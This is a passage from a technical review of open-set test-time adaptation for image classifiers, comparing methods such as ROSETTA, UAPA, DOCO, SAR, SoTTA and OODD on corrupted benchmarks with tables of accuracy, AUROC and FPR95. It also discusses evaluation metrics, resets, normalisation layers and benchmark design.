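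Here $c$ is the predicted class and $\mu_c$ is a typical feature vector for it, which ROSETTA calls a prototype. The prototype starts as the class's final-layer weights. After each batch, it moves 0.5% of the way towards the average features of the presumed ID images with that label, so it can follow a gradual change in conditions. Making $h(x)$ longer doesn't change the angular loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of $h(x)$.

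The feature-norm loss shrinks the features of presumed OOD images:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{OOD}}|}\sum_{x\in B_{\text{OOD}}}\sum_j |h_j(x)|.$$

The complete objective is $L_{\text{ID}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{ang}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{norm}}$, where $L_{\text{ID}}$ contains the terms kept from UniEnt.

Shorter feature vectors usually produce smaller logits and an energy score that marks the image as less familiar. The order of the classes can change too, because the loss pushes every active feature down at the same rate, whatever its size. If the features shrank in proportion to their size, the order would stay the same, and a foggy image of a dog placed in the wrong group would keep its label. The updates also change scales and shifts that all images share.

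In the ablation by Zhao and colleagues, the feature-norm loss still lowers accuracy. The table compares it with UniEnt's loss for presumed OOD images, with all figures given as changes in percentage points. The first two columns of figures show changes from the same network, which lowers entropy only on presumed ID images. The last column shows the further change when the feature-norm loss is added to the angular loss.

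| Base and dataset | Raising entropy (UniEnt) | Angular loss | Feature-norm loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, CIFAR-10-C | −0.73 | +0.62 | −1.32 |
| Tent, CIFAR-100-C | −0.23 | +1.58 | −1.68 |
| EATA, CIFAR-10-C | −1.22 | +1.01 | −1.12 |
| EATA, CIFAR-100-C | −0.71 | +1.96 | −0.66 |

With Tent, the feature-norm loss lowered accuracy more than raising entropy did, and with EATA it lowered accuracy by about the same amount. ROSETTA is slightly more accurate than UniEnt because the angular loss first raises accuracy. The two goals therefore still conflict, but the gain from the angular loss largely offsets the drop in accuracy. The feature-norm loss did raise AUROC by 6 to 10 points in these four cases.

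Zhao and colleagues claim to have separated the goals. As further support, they report that accuracy held steady as they increased the weights on ROSETTA's losses. But they increased both weights together, so the angular loss could have raised accuracy enough to hide a drop caused by the feature-norm loss.

### Where ROSETTA improves both goals

Each cell lists accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, in per cent. The new-class images for ImageNet-C come from a corrupted version of ImageNet-O.

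| Base | Addition | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | None | 79.38 / 65.39 / 95.94 | 54.74 / 65.00 / 94.79 | 45.82 / 51.34 / 96.47 |
| Tent | UniEnt+ | 84.03 / 93.18 / 32.74 | 58.58 / 91.39 / 41.09 | 46.87 / 55.86 / 95.10 |
| Tent | ROSETTA | 84.34 / 93.75 / 29.91 | 59.39 / 91.54 / 37.30 | 48.01 / 57.35 / 95.08 |
| EATA | None | 80.92 / 84.32 / 71.66 | 60.63 / 88.64 / 50.18 | 51.40 / 53.10 / 95.18 |
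| EATA | UniEnt+ | 85.18 / 96.97 / 14.28 | 59.71 / 94.23 / 26.87 | 51.57 / 59.45 / 93.60 |
| EATA | ROSETTA | 85.42 / 97.53 / 11.94 | 61.76 / 94.61 / 25.04 | 50.65 / 60.37 / 93.50 |
| OSTTA | None | 84.44 / 72.74 / 77.02 | 60.03 / 75.37 / 82.75 | 47.91 / 52.93 / 96.15 |
| OSTTA | UniEnt+ | 84.30 / 97.38 / 11.56 | 58.93 / 95.42 / 20.59 | 47.47 / 55.67 / 95.16 |
| OSTTA | ROSETTA | 85.56 / 96.12 / 18.96 | 60.06 / 93.06 / 31.44 | 47.95 / 57.70 / 94.47 |

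Zhao and colleagues also tested Tiny-ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes. Across the three base methods and four datasets, adding ROSETTA raised both accuracy and AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, though two of the accuracy gains were below 0.05 points, too small to mean anything. In the remaining case, EATA on ImageNet-C, accuracy fell by 0.75 points. Adding UniEnt raised both measures in seven of the 12 cases.

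Zhao and colleagues write that ROSETTA is consistently best on the CIFAR sets, both at classifying known classes and at rejecting new ones. Their results with OSTTA as the base method contradict this. ROSETTA was more accurate than UniEnt+, but it accepted 18.96% of corrupted house numbers on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 11.56% for UniEnt+, and the gap was wider on CIFAR-100-C. A developer using OSTTA still has to choose between accuracy on known classes and rejection of new ones.

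None of the additions makes detection usable on ImageNet-C. The best FPR95 in the table is 93.50%, and random guessing would give 95%.

ROSETTA also relies on known images having longer feature vectors than new ones, which isn't always true. When Zhao and colleagues used vector length as the detection score on Tiny-ImageNet-C, AUROC for the first corruption was 48.25%, slightly worse than guessing. AUROC rose as adaptation went on. They don't know why the known images start out with shorter vectors.

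### Other designs from 2026

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) test whether better sorting resolves the conflict in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. Their method, UAPA, keeps both entropy updates but sorts the images by a combination of two scores. One is the angle between an image's features and the nearest class weights in the original network. The other grows when the current network's logits are small, which they treat as a lack of evidence for any class. UAPA also keeps a prototype for each class, pulls presumed ID images towards the prototype of their predicted class, and pushes presumed OOD images away from the nearest prototype.

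With Tent as the base, UAPA reached 84.53% accuracy and an FPR95 of 13.57% on CIFAR-10-C. Replacing its filter with UniEnt's barely changed accuracy (84.45%) and raised FPR95 to 18.16%. On CIFAR-100-C, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 0.94 points. Better filtering therefore helps, but the prototypes account for much of the improvement in detection, since FPR95 on CIFAR-10-C was 26.05% without the losses that use them.

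On OSTTA, where UniEnt had lost two points of accuracy, UAPA raised accuracy slightly, from 84.24% to 84.55%, and AUROC from 72.67% to 92.58%. UniEnt had a higher AUROC on OSTTA, at 96.20%, so UAPA may have kept its accuracy partly because it improved detection less. On COME, a more cautious alternative to Tent, UAPA raised AUROC from 75.34% to 79.53% but lowered accuracy from 85.31% to 84.87%. Hu and colleagues used a single random seed, so UAPA's small changes in accuracy might not recur with other seeds.

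Their comparison also casts doubt on ROSETTA's detection results. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, they measured an AUROC of 85.06% and an FPR95 of 66.00% for ROSETTA, against 93.75% and 29.91% in its own paper. They used batches of 100 images instead of 200, but their UniEnt results nearly matched the original ones. Their ROSETTA figures are close to those Zhao and colleagues report without the feature-norm loss (85.63% and 65.67%), so the weight on that loss may have been too low in the rerun.

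House numbers are easy for a classifier of animals and vehicles to detect as outliers, so Hu and colleagues ran a harder test, with four fifths of the CIFAR classes as known and the rest as new. UAPA had 74.47% accuracy and an AUROC of 64.30%, UniEnt had 73.70% and 62.21%, and ROSETTA had 71.78% and 61.44%. Recomputing the batch statistics gave 72.70% and 62.06%, both higher than ROSETTA's results. The large gains in detection on the standard test may therefore be weak evidence of how well these methods detect new classes that resemble the known ones.

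Other methods do not update on outliers. In *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) lower entropy on presumed ID images and exclude the rest. They object that UniEnt fits symmetric bell curves to similarity scores that are skewed, and instead choose the threshold that minimizes the variation in scores within each group.

DOCO, which Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, introduced in April, uses neither entropy update. It freezes a vision transformer and learns eight extra input vectors, called prompts, that the network processes along with each image. The prompts learn only from presumed ID images. With $m$ and $s$ as the mean and standard deviation of those images' features, and $m_0$ and $s_0$ as the same quantities for clean training images, the main loss is

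$$L_{\text{stat}} = \|m - m_0\| + \|s - s_0\|.$$

A second loss preserves the similarities between images, so that a batch with only cats and dogs isn't pushed to resemble all 1,000 classes. DOCO then applies the new prompts to the presumed OOD images in the same batch. If the prompts cancel the effect of fog, a foggy leaf mistakenly placed in that group looks more like a leaf again, and a foggy flower more like a flower. A filter mistake therefore doesn't train the network to be unsure about a known class.

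The results on ImageNet-C are averages over six sets of new classes with the same corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 49.8% | 68.0% |
| EATA | 52.9% | 67.3% |
| EATA with UniEnt+ | 57.8% | 77.0% |
| DOCO | 61.5% | 82.7% |

DOCO had the highest accuracy and AUROC on all six sets. Its accuracy was about the same with new classes in the stream as without them (60.6%). Removing the effect of the corruption thus improved both accuracy and detection, and detection didn't require training on suspected outliers.

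The comparison doesn't show how much of DOCO's advantage comes from the outlier update, because DOCO also trains different parameters and uses statistics from 300 clean images. DOCO's lead was less consistent on LAION-C, a set with more extreme distortions. Its average accuracy there was 25.4%, against 23.8% for UniEnt+. But when the new classes were outdoor and indoor scenes from the SUN collection, DOCO was slightly less accurate (23.2% against 23.6%), though it had a higher AUROC (71.2% against 64.5%).

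## A 2026 benchmark of accuracy on known classes against rejection of new ones

When Gao and colleagues added UniEnt to Tent, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 79.38% to 84.31%. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, a June 2026 benchmark by Zefeng Li and Evan Shelhamer, reports a drop from 85.26% to 84.64% for the same comparison. Both tests apparently started from the same network, and UniEnt improved detection of house numbers in both. Whether UniEnt appears to lower accuracy therefore depends on the test procedure.

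Li and Shelhamer compared Tent, OSTTA and UniEnt with SAR and SoTTA, two methods designed to keep updates stable. Like the earlier tests of UniEnt, their main tests used streams of corrupted images in which half of each batch showed new classes. For CIFAR-10-C, the far OOD images were house numbers (SVHN-C) and the near ones came from CIFAR-100-C. For ImageNet-C, the far OOD images were textures and the near ones came from ImageNet-O.

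### Counting rejected images as errors

Ordinary ID accuracy ignores rejection. Li and Shelhamer also use a stricter count, in which a known image is correct only if the detector accepts it and the classifier gives it the right label. Call the share of such images the delivered accuracy, $A(t)$, at threshold $t$, and let $R(t)$ be the share of OOD images that the detector rejects. Mixed accuracy is the mean of the two:

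$$M(t) = \frac{A(t)+R(t)}{2}.$$

A detector that rejects every image has a mixed accuracy of 50%, so a useful method has to score considerably higher.

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of $A(t)$ plotted against $1-R(t)$, the share of OOD images accepted. It also equals the probability that a random ID image is classified correctly and scores higher than a random OOD image, so it can't exceed either ID accuracy or AUROC.

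The H-score combines three separate results. Zhao and colleagues report it for a test on action videos, and their figures match the harmonic mean

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{AUROC}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{FPR95}}}.$$

The H-score is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any one of its parts is low. One unadapted network in that test had 57.28% accuracy, an AUROC of 45.90% and an FPR95 of 87.53%, which enters the score as 12.47% (100% minus FPR95). Its H-score was 25.12%, while the ordinary mean of the three parts would be 38.55%.

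The H-score does not depend on which ID images the detector rejects. Suppose two models each receive ten ID and ten OOD images and label eight of the ID images correctly. In both models, eight ID images score higher than every OOD image, and the other two score higher than only five OOD images. Model A mislabels its two low-scoring ID images, while model B labels its two correctly and mislabels two of the high-scoring ones. The threshold lies just above the highest OOD score.

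| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy before rejection | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| FPR95 | 50% | 50% |
| H-score | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Delivered accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Mixed accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| OSCR | 80% | 70% |

Model B's users lose two correct labels and receive two wrong ones. Delivered accuracy, mixed accuracy and OSCR all reflect the lost labels. None of them improves when model A rejects its two mislabelled images, because a mislabelled image counts as an error whether or not the detector accepts it.

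Real networks are more like model A. On CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted network had an accuracy of 81.74%, an AUROC of 77.89% and an OSCR of 68.44%. Correctly labelled images therefore outscored house numbers in 84% of pairs (68.44/81.74), while mislabelled images did so in only 52%. After Tent's updates, these shares fell to 75% and 43%.

### How the choice of threshold changes the result

Li and Shelhamer used entropy as the detection score and found two thresholds for each method, one that gives the best ID accuracy and one that gives the best mixed accuracy. The first accepts nearly every image. The last three columns of the table use the second, with house numbers as the OOD images.

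| Method | Delivered accuracy at the best ID threshold | Delivered accuracy | OOD images rejected | Mixed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.26% | 70.19% | 59.79% | 64.99% |
| OSTTA | 85.10% | 69.43% | 65.24% | 67.34% |
| UniEnt | 84.65% | 65.22% | 89.54% | 77.38% |
| SAR | 85.49% | 66.08% | 78.50% | 72.29% |
| SoTTA | 86.15% | 72.98% | 43.97% | 58.48% |

At the threshold that is best for ID accuracy, the methods differ by only 1.5 points. SoTTA ranks first, so it would look like the best method in a study that reported only ID accuracy, but it rejects the fewest house numbers at the other threshold.

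Every method loses many correct labels on known images when it rejects new classes. Moving to the second threshold loses about 1,500 correct labels per 10,000 known images with Tent and about 1,940 with UniEnt, but with UniEnt the detector then rejects nine out of ten house numbers.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the share of new images in the stream, but mixed accuracy gives known and new images equal weight. If the same rates held when 90% of images were known, Tent without rejection would handle 76.7% of all images correctly, while UniEnt at this threshold would handle 67.7%. An operator with such a stream would want a threshold that rejects fewer images.

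Mixed accuracy can also stay nearly the same when delivered accuracy and rejection change. When Li and Shelhamer replaced entropy with MSP, UniEnt's mixed accuracy was almost unchanged at 77.46%, but its delivered accuracy rose to 70.84% and the share of house numbers it rejected fell to 84.08%.

These thresholds do not depend on tuning to the test corruptions, since Li and Shelhamer got the same ones by tuning on four others, including speckle noise and spatter. Tuning for mixed accuracy still requires images known to be OOD, which an operator may not have.

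### The filters of SAR and SoTTA

Niu, Wu and colleagues introduced SAR in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) after seeing networks collapse during Tent's updates. Under severe noise, one network began predicting the same class for every image. As the collapse began, the gradients suddenly grew and then fell almost to zero, which suggests that some images were causing large, harmful updates.

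The typical size of a gradient varies between networks and corruptions, so a general limit on it is hard to set. SAR instead skips images whose entropy is above a fixed limit, since the range of entropy depends only on the number of classes. This removes unreliable predictions and some of the large gradients.

Some low-entropy images also have large gradients. To make the network less sensitive to them, SAR minimizes the highest entropy that any small change $\epsilon$ to the weights $\theta$ could produce:

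$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;H(x;\theta+\epsilon).$$

Two settings of the weights might both give an entropy of 0.1, but a change of size $\rho$ can raise it to 0.9 from the first and only to 0.2 from the second. SAR is designed to reach the second, where a bad step would do less damage. To do this, it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

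SAR also restores the original weights automatically when a running average of the entropy becomes very low, because a collapsed network makes near-certain predictions for every image.

SoTTA (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines the same kind of update with a memory of 64 images. Only images with an MSP above a threshold enter the memory. Each admitted image replaces one from the most common predicted class in the memory, which keeps the classes roughly balanced. This helps because a network often assigns many outliers to the same few classes. SoTTA updates the network from the memory after every 64 incoming images.

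In Gong and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18, outliers in the stream lowered Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 81.0% to 52.1%. SoTTA's accuracy fell from 82.2% without outliers to 80.0% with images of random noise in the stream. The tests measured accuracy only on images of known classes, so they could not detect the weak rejection that Li and Shelhamer later found.

Li and Shelhamer also tested how well each method's own filter sorts the images. The last column repeats the mixed accuracy from the best entropy threshold.

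| Method | ID images kept and correctly labelled | OOD images filtered out | Mixed accuracy | With the best entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEnt | 68.50% | 77.04% | 72.77% | 77.38% |
| SoTTA | 61.39% | 68.02% | 64.71% | 58.48% |
| OSTTA | 51.98% | 52.61% | 52.30% | 67.34% |
| SAR | 81.94% | 8.96% | 45.45% | 72.29% |

OSTTA's filter is barely better than rejecting everything, and SAR's is worse by this measure. It lets 91% of house numbers into the updates, which is less surprising because Niu and colleagues designed it to remove unstable images, not new classes. Yet SAR's AUROC was 80.91%, compared with 70.02% for Tent. SAR's sharpness-aware step may explain more of this difference than its filter.

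SoTTA's filter is a threshold on MSP, yet its mixed accuracy was higher than the 56.74% that the best MSP threshold gave in the other analysis. No threshold can do better than the best one on the same scores, so the two analyses presumably used predictions from different stages of the updates.

### A control without outliers

Measuring the damage from outliers also requires a run without them, which Li and Shelhamer included for every method. Each table cell lists ID accuracy with no OOD images, with near-OOD images and with far-OOD images.

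| Method | CIFAR-10-C, with resets | ImageNet-C, without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 87.93 / 87.23 / 85.27 | 9.64 / 5.61 / 2.46 |
| OSTTA | 87.69 / 86.71 / 85.11 | 40.61 / 38.30 / 35.24 |
| UniEnt | 83.84 / 85.61 / 84.65 | 37.30 / 35.48 / 34.36 |
| SAR | 86.50 / 86.93 / 85.49 | 31.67 / 31.03 / 29.80 |
| SoTTA | 87.68 / 86.87 / 86.26 | 6.78 / 3.92 / 2.23 |

The unadapted ImageNet network had 18.2% accuracy. Tent lowered this to 9.64% without outliers and to 2.46% with textures in the stream. More than half of the 15.7-point loss therefore happened without outliers, but running only the test with textures would make the outliers seem responsible for all of it. SoTTA collapsed in the same way, although Gong and colleagues designed it to be robust.

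Tent does not always collapse on ImageNet-C. Zhao and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 trained on artificially altered images and measured 45.93% accuracy without OOD images and 45.82% with them. Different starting weights, different learning rates, or both may explain the contrast. On CIFAR-100-C, Gao and colleagues found that raising Tent's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.005 lowered OSCR from 48.36% to 10.60%.

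A control run without outliers can also reveal harm caused by the protection itself. UniEnt, which splits every batch in two, had its lowest CIFAR-10-C accuracy when there were no outliers. The effect can be larger on ImageNet-C, where Zhao and colleagues measured 46.87% accuracy for UniEnt+ with outliers and 39.96% without them. A developer who tests only streams with many outliers could miss that loss.

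Near OOD images reduced accuracy on known classes less than far ones did for nearly every method. Li and Shelhamer suggest that adapting to a corrupted photograph of an unknown object also helps with corrupted photographs of known objects. They also say that near OOD images are harder to reject, with lower OOD accuracy for all methods. Their tables show this for UniEnt, whose rejection rate at the best entropy threshold fell from 89.54% on far images to 84.62% on near ones. But Tent's rate rose from 59.79% to 63.91%, and SoTTA's from 43.97% to 63.45%.

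### Whether resets explain the different results for Tent

On CIFAR-10-C, Li and Shelhamer restored the original weights after each corruption, while Gao and colleagues never restored them. The ROSETTA paper repeats the results from Gao and colleagues. Each cell lists accuracy, AUROC and FPR95 in per cent, and the OOD images are house numbers.

| Method | Without resets (Gao and colleagues) | With resets (Li and Shelhamer) |
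|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | 81.73 / 77.89 / 79.45 | 81.74 / 77.89 / 79.46 |
| Tent | 79.38 / 65.39 / 95.94 | 85.26 / 70.02 / 82.73 |
| OSTTA | 84.44 / 72.74 / 77.02 | 85.13 / 74.48 / 79.86 |
| UniEnt | 84.31 / 92.28 / 36.74 | 84.64 / 87.22 / 61.34 |

Li and Shelhamer describe the network as a WideResNet-28-10, while Gao and colleagues describe it as a WideResNet-40-2. But their results for the unadapted network agree to within 0.01 points, so they almost certainly used the same weights. Both tests used batches of 200 images, half of which showed house numbers.

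Several results suggest that resets explain much of Tent's 5.9-point difference. Without resets, Tent's accuracy keeps falling, as the earlier ten-pass test showed. Outliers also do more harm when their effects can accumulate. They lowered Tent's accuracy by 2.7 points in the test with resets and by 6.5 points, from 85.85% to 79.38%, in the tests without resets.

UniEnt's results fit the same explanation. Its accuracy was similar in both tests, but its FPR95 was far better without resets, when it could keep what it had learned about house numbers from one corruption to the next.

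The evidence is still indirect, because a lower learning rate could also produce this pattern by limiting Tent's damage and slowing UniEnt's progress. Running one program with and without resets, with all other settings equal, would show whether the resets cause it, but neither group reports such a comparison.

Resets also change the apparent trade-off. With them, UniEnt slightly lowers accuracy and greatly improves detection, but without them it seems to improve both, because it prevents damage that Tent would otherwise accumulate. The benchmark marks each change of corruption, but a camera in changing weather gets no such signal. Its operator would have to reset the model on a schedule or use an automatic trigger like SAR's.

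### How many outliers arrive, and when

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* criticises an earlier benchmark as unrealistic for using equal numbers of ID and OOD images. Li and Shelhamer also used equal numbers in their main tests, but they varied the OOD share in a test on ImageNet-C, with ImageNet-O as the source of new classes. As the share rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 32.4% with UniEnt, from 40.1% to 35.0% with OSTTA, and from 29.6% to 18.4% with SAR.

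A higher OOD share may do harm in more than one way. At 75%, a batch of 64 contains 16 known images, compared with 48 at 25%, so the network needs three times as many updates to process the same number of known images. Keeping the number of updates constant could separate this effect from the others.

Li and Shelhamer also tested bursts, in which one, two or three batches of only OOD images come between batches of only known images. They conclude that the methods are highly sensitive to mixed batches but largely insensitive to bursts. This comparison is misleading because the bursts have overall OOD shares of 50%, 67% and 75%, a narrower range than in the mixed batches. At equal shares, accuracy in the two settings is much more similar than their conclusion suggests.

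| Method | 50% OOD, mixed batches | 50% OOD, separate batches | 75% OOD, mixed batches | 75% OOD, separate batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5.6% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| OSTTA | 38.3% | 37.8% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| UniEnt | 35.5% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| SoTTA | 3.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| SAR | 26.3% | 13.9% | 18.4% | 19.2% |

For every method except SAR, the overall share mattered much more than the arrangement. SAR's results are hard to interpret because they also differ between experiments. When half the images were near OOD, its accuracy was 31.03% in the control experiment and 26.3% here.

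Li and Shelhamer report that detection worsened consistently as the share of OOD data increased, but UniEnt's AUROC rose from 47.2% to 53.6%. No method detected new classes usefully in this experiment with a batch-normalised ResNet-50, since every AUROC was between 39% and 54%.

Results from smaller networks give some evidence about streams with few outliers. On CIFAR-100-C, Gao and colleagues measured an OSCR of 47.68% for Tent with one image from a new class for every five from known classes, and 42.16% with equal numbers. UniEnt's OSCR was nearly the same in both cases, at 56.84% and 56.26%.

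### Normalisation layers

With batch normalisation, an image of a house number can change how the network processes an image of a dog in the same batch. Group normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from groups of channels within one image. Layer normalisation, common in vision transformers, also uses only one image at a time. With either of these two methods, other images in the batch can't affect the result directly, but they can still affect it through updates to the shared weights.

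Niu and colleagues identify three conditions that distort batch statistics: several corruptions in one batch, very small batches, and an uneven mixture of classes. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up to SAR, reports that Tent works much worse on a batch-normalised ResNet-50 when batches contain fewer than eight images. Networks with group or layer normalisation were less sensitive to batch size, but Niu and colleagues found that these networks can also collapse under severe corruption.

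Small batches cause problems beyond poor statistics. On CIFAR-100-C with batches of eight, Gao and colleagues measured an OSCR of 38.61% when the network only recomputed its statistics and 0.95% when it also took Tent's training steps. Small batches also mean more steps, each with a noisier gradient, so the learning rate may need to be lower.

Li and Shelhamer tested SAR with all three kinds of layer on ImageNet-C, with near OOD images.

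| Network | Accuracy at 25 / 50 / 75% OOD | AUROC at 25 / 50 / 75% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 29.63 / 26.30 / 18.42 | 41.41 / 41.05 / 43.78 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 35.26 / 30.22 / 28.67 | 51.25 / 51.67 / 52.86 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 54.44 / 53.73 / 55.58 | 69.25 / 68.51 / 70.95 |

The transformer was the most accurate and the most stable. Its architecture differs from the ResNets' in many ways, so layer normalisation may not be the only reason. The two ResNets are more similar to each other, and the one with group normalisation lost 6.6 points of accuracy, compared with 11.2 for the one with batch normalisation.

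The transformer's OSCR fell from 44.15% to 38.61% as the OOD share rose from 25% to 75%, although its accuracy and AUROC both rose slightly. The figures at the 75% share imply that mislabelled ID images scored higher than OOD images in 73% of pairs, while correctly labelled ones did so in only 69%. Either this network behaved like model B in the example, or one of the figures is wrong.

The conflict between accuracy on known classes and rejection of new ones persists on a more stable network. Gao and colleagues tested UniEnt on a transformer whose accuracy on ImageNet-C was 56.59% before adaptation. Tent raised this to 62.85%, and adding UniEnt lowered it to 58.81% while improving AUROC from 59.51% to 67.10%. With EATA, adding UniEnt lowered accuracy by six points. On a ResNet-50, where Tent was weaker, adding UniEnt raised Tent's accuracy by 1.7 points.

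### Sigmoid outputs during adaptation

Li and Shelhamer propose a simple baseline that replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid output for each class, as in Shah's apple-leaf classifier. They first fine-tuned only the final layer on clean images, so that the network started with almost the same clean accuracy as with softmax (93.90% compared with 93.91%). Tent then updated the network by lowering the entropy of the sigmoid outputs.

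With softmax, lowering entropy always raises the probability of some class, but with sigmoid outputs it can lower every probability. For an output with logit $f_k$ and probability $q_k$, a step of size $\eta$ on the usual two-way entropy, applied directly to the logit, changes it by

$$\Delta f_k = \eta\, f_k\, q_k\,(1-q_k).$$

A class's logit is negative when its probability is below 50%, and the step then makes it more negative. If an image of a house number has probabilities of 30%, 10% and 5% for three classes, all three fall, which raises the network's confidence that the image belongs to none of them. The step would also push a foggy photograph of a dog towards rejection if the probability of "dog" were only 40%.

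On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers as the outliers, Tent lowered AUROC from 77.89% to 70.02% with softmax outputs but raised it from 80.63% to 83.01% with sigmoid outputs. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 85.26% and 85.08% respectively. UniEnt had a higher AUROC, at 87.22%. With near-OOD images, sigmoid Tent matched UniEnt's detection and was slightly more accurate.

The detection score matters for this baseline too. At the best threshold for house numbers, its mixed accuracy was 74.78% with the maximum probability and 61.41% with entropy.

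Li and Shelhamer say that sigmoid outputs reduce accuracy by less than one point in most cases. The loss was much larger on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. With ImageNet-O as the OOD set, sigmoid outputs gave 33.29% accuracy and 56.61% AUROC, compared with 40.96% and 51.41% for softmax. Sigmoid outputs also did not prevent Tent's collapse on ImageNet-C, where accuracy was 9.94% even without outliers.

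The ImageNet-R test also reversed the earlier ranking of methods. SoTTA, the weakest detector on CIFAR-10-C, had an AUROC of 78.01%, while UniEnt's was 39.16%. The known images were renditions, and the new ones were mostly ordinary photographs. UniEnt's filter may have misclassified known images as new because of their unusual style.

### Following detection through a sequence of updates

An average over a whole stream can hide a gradual decline. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, define measures that track detection over time. They study networks that learn new classes in stages, with OOD images that belong to none of the stages. If $\text{AUROC}_i(t)$ measures how well the network separates the classes of stage $i$ from OOD images after stage $t$, then OOD forgetting for those classes is

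$$D_i = \text{AUROC}_i(i) - \text{AUROC}_i(N),$$

where $N$ is the last stage. They average $D_i$ over the earlier stages. They also report average incremental AUROC, which is the mean over all checkpoints, with each checkpoint covering every class learned so far.

OOD forgetting can be small even when average AUROC is low. If AUROC for the earliest classes is 90%, 65%, 70% and 88% at four successive checkpoints, OOD forgetting is only 2 points, but the average is 78.25% because detection was poor at the two middle checkpoints.

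In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a network learned two classes at a time while replaying stored images of earlier ones. Accuracy on the earliest classes stayed high, but AUROC for them fell by 35 points. Replay preserved the order of the old classes' logits but not their size. The mean negative energy of the earliest classes fell from about 18 to 6, into the range of the OOD images.

TOOD reverses part of this loss without training. It computes a separate energy for each stage's classes, corrects the shift with a few stored images, and uses the largest corrected value. It raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 61.2% to 69.3% when used with DER, a replay method. It made no real difference for a method that already keeps the logits of old and new classes at similar sizes.

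Tent and UniEnt do not add classes, so their logits shrink or grow for other reasons, but the same measures apply if each corruption or month of use counts as a stage. Tent with UniEnt kept its accuracy over ten passes through CIFAR-10-C, but its detection worsened, with FPR95 rising from 36.74% to 51.48%.

### Measurements for a sound test

A test that can separate these effects should report:

- ID accuracy for the unadapted network, for recomputed batch statistics alone, and for the full method, each with and without OOD images in the stream
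- delivered accuracy and the share of OOD images rejected, at a threshold that the developer could have chosen before deployment, along with OSCR
- results for near and far OOD images at several OOD shares, including streams with very few outliers
- results with and without resets, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of updates
- accuracy and detection on a fixed set of held-out images at regular intervals, with the variation between runs

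## OODD and TINS: learning from test images while the classifier stays fixed

AUTO, Tent and UniEnt change the network that assigns the labels, so any of their updates can reduce accuracy. A developer can prevent this by keeping the classifier fixed and updating only the detector on the stream. *OODD* describes a detector that stores features of suspected OOD images and compares later images with them. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a model that links images with text, but stores learned descriptions instead of image features.

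A classifier with fixed weights always gives the same image the same label, provided that its normalisation layers also keep their stored statistics. Fixing the classifier therefore prevents it from starting to mislabel images it used to label correctly. However, the detector can still reject an image from a known class, such as a photograph that the classifier correctly labels "dog".

### OODD's two dictionaries

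Before deployment, OODD builds a dictionary of ID features. It takes four random crops of each training image and keeps the one the classifier labels most confidently. In each class, it then keeps the half of these crops with the highest confidence. This dictionary doesn't change during use.

The first score, $S_{\text{in}}(x)$, is the image's $m$-th highest cosine similarity to the stored ID features, with $m = 10$ on CIFAR-100. Cosine similarity measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

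The second dictionary stores features of suspected OOD images in a queue of 512 entries on CIFAR-100 and 2,048 on ImageNet. Once the queue is full, a new image replaces the entry with the highest $S_{\text{in}}$, but only if its own $S_{\text{in}}$ is lower. The queue thus keeps the least familiar images seen so far. To stabilize the early scores, OODD starts the queue with low-confidence crops of training images and keeps a few more such crops permanently.

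The final score subtracts the image's fifth-highest similarity to the stored OOD features:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{in}}(x) - \cos\big(h(x),\, h^{\text{OOD}}_{(5)}\big).$$

Suppose a dog in an odd pose and a flower both have an $S_{\text{in}}$ of 0.70. If their fifth-highest similarities to the OOD features are 0.50 and 0.90, their final scores are 0.20 and −0.20, so the detector can separate them. OODD updates the queue with each batch of 512 images and takes no training steps.

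### Detection with one source and with several

*OODD* compares detectors on the same trained networks, a ResNet-18 for the first three datasets and a ResNet-50 for the last. KNN uses only stored ID features, and TULIP is another test-time method. The last three columns list FPR95 on near OOD images, then on far ones.

| Known classes | ID accuracy, all detectors | KNN | TULIP | OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
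| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 34.01% / 24.27% | 33.80% / 24.43% | 36.01% / 17.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 61.22% / 53.65% | 55.07% / 58.17% | 56.98% / 24.74% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 86.37% | 60.18% / 27.27% | 54.51% / 33.94% | 53.70% / 20.89% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.18% | 70.87% / 34.13% | 64.96% / 48.01% | 71.41% / 27.63% |

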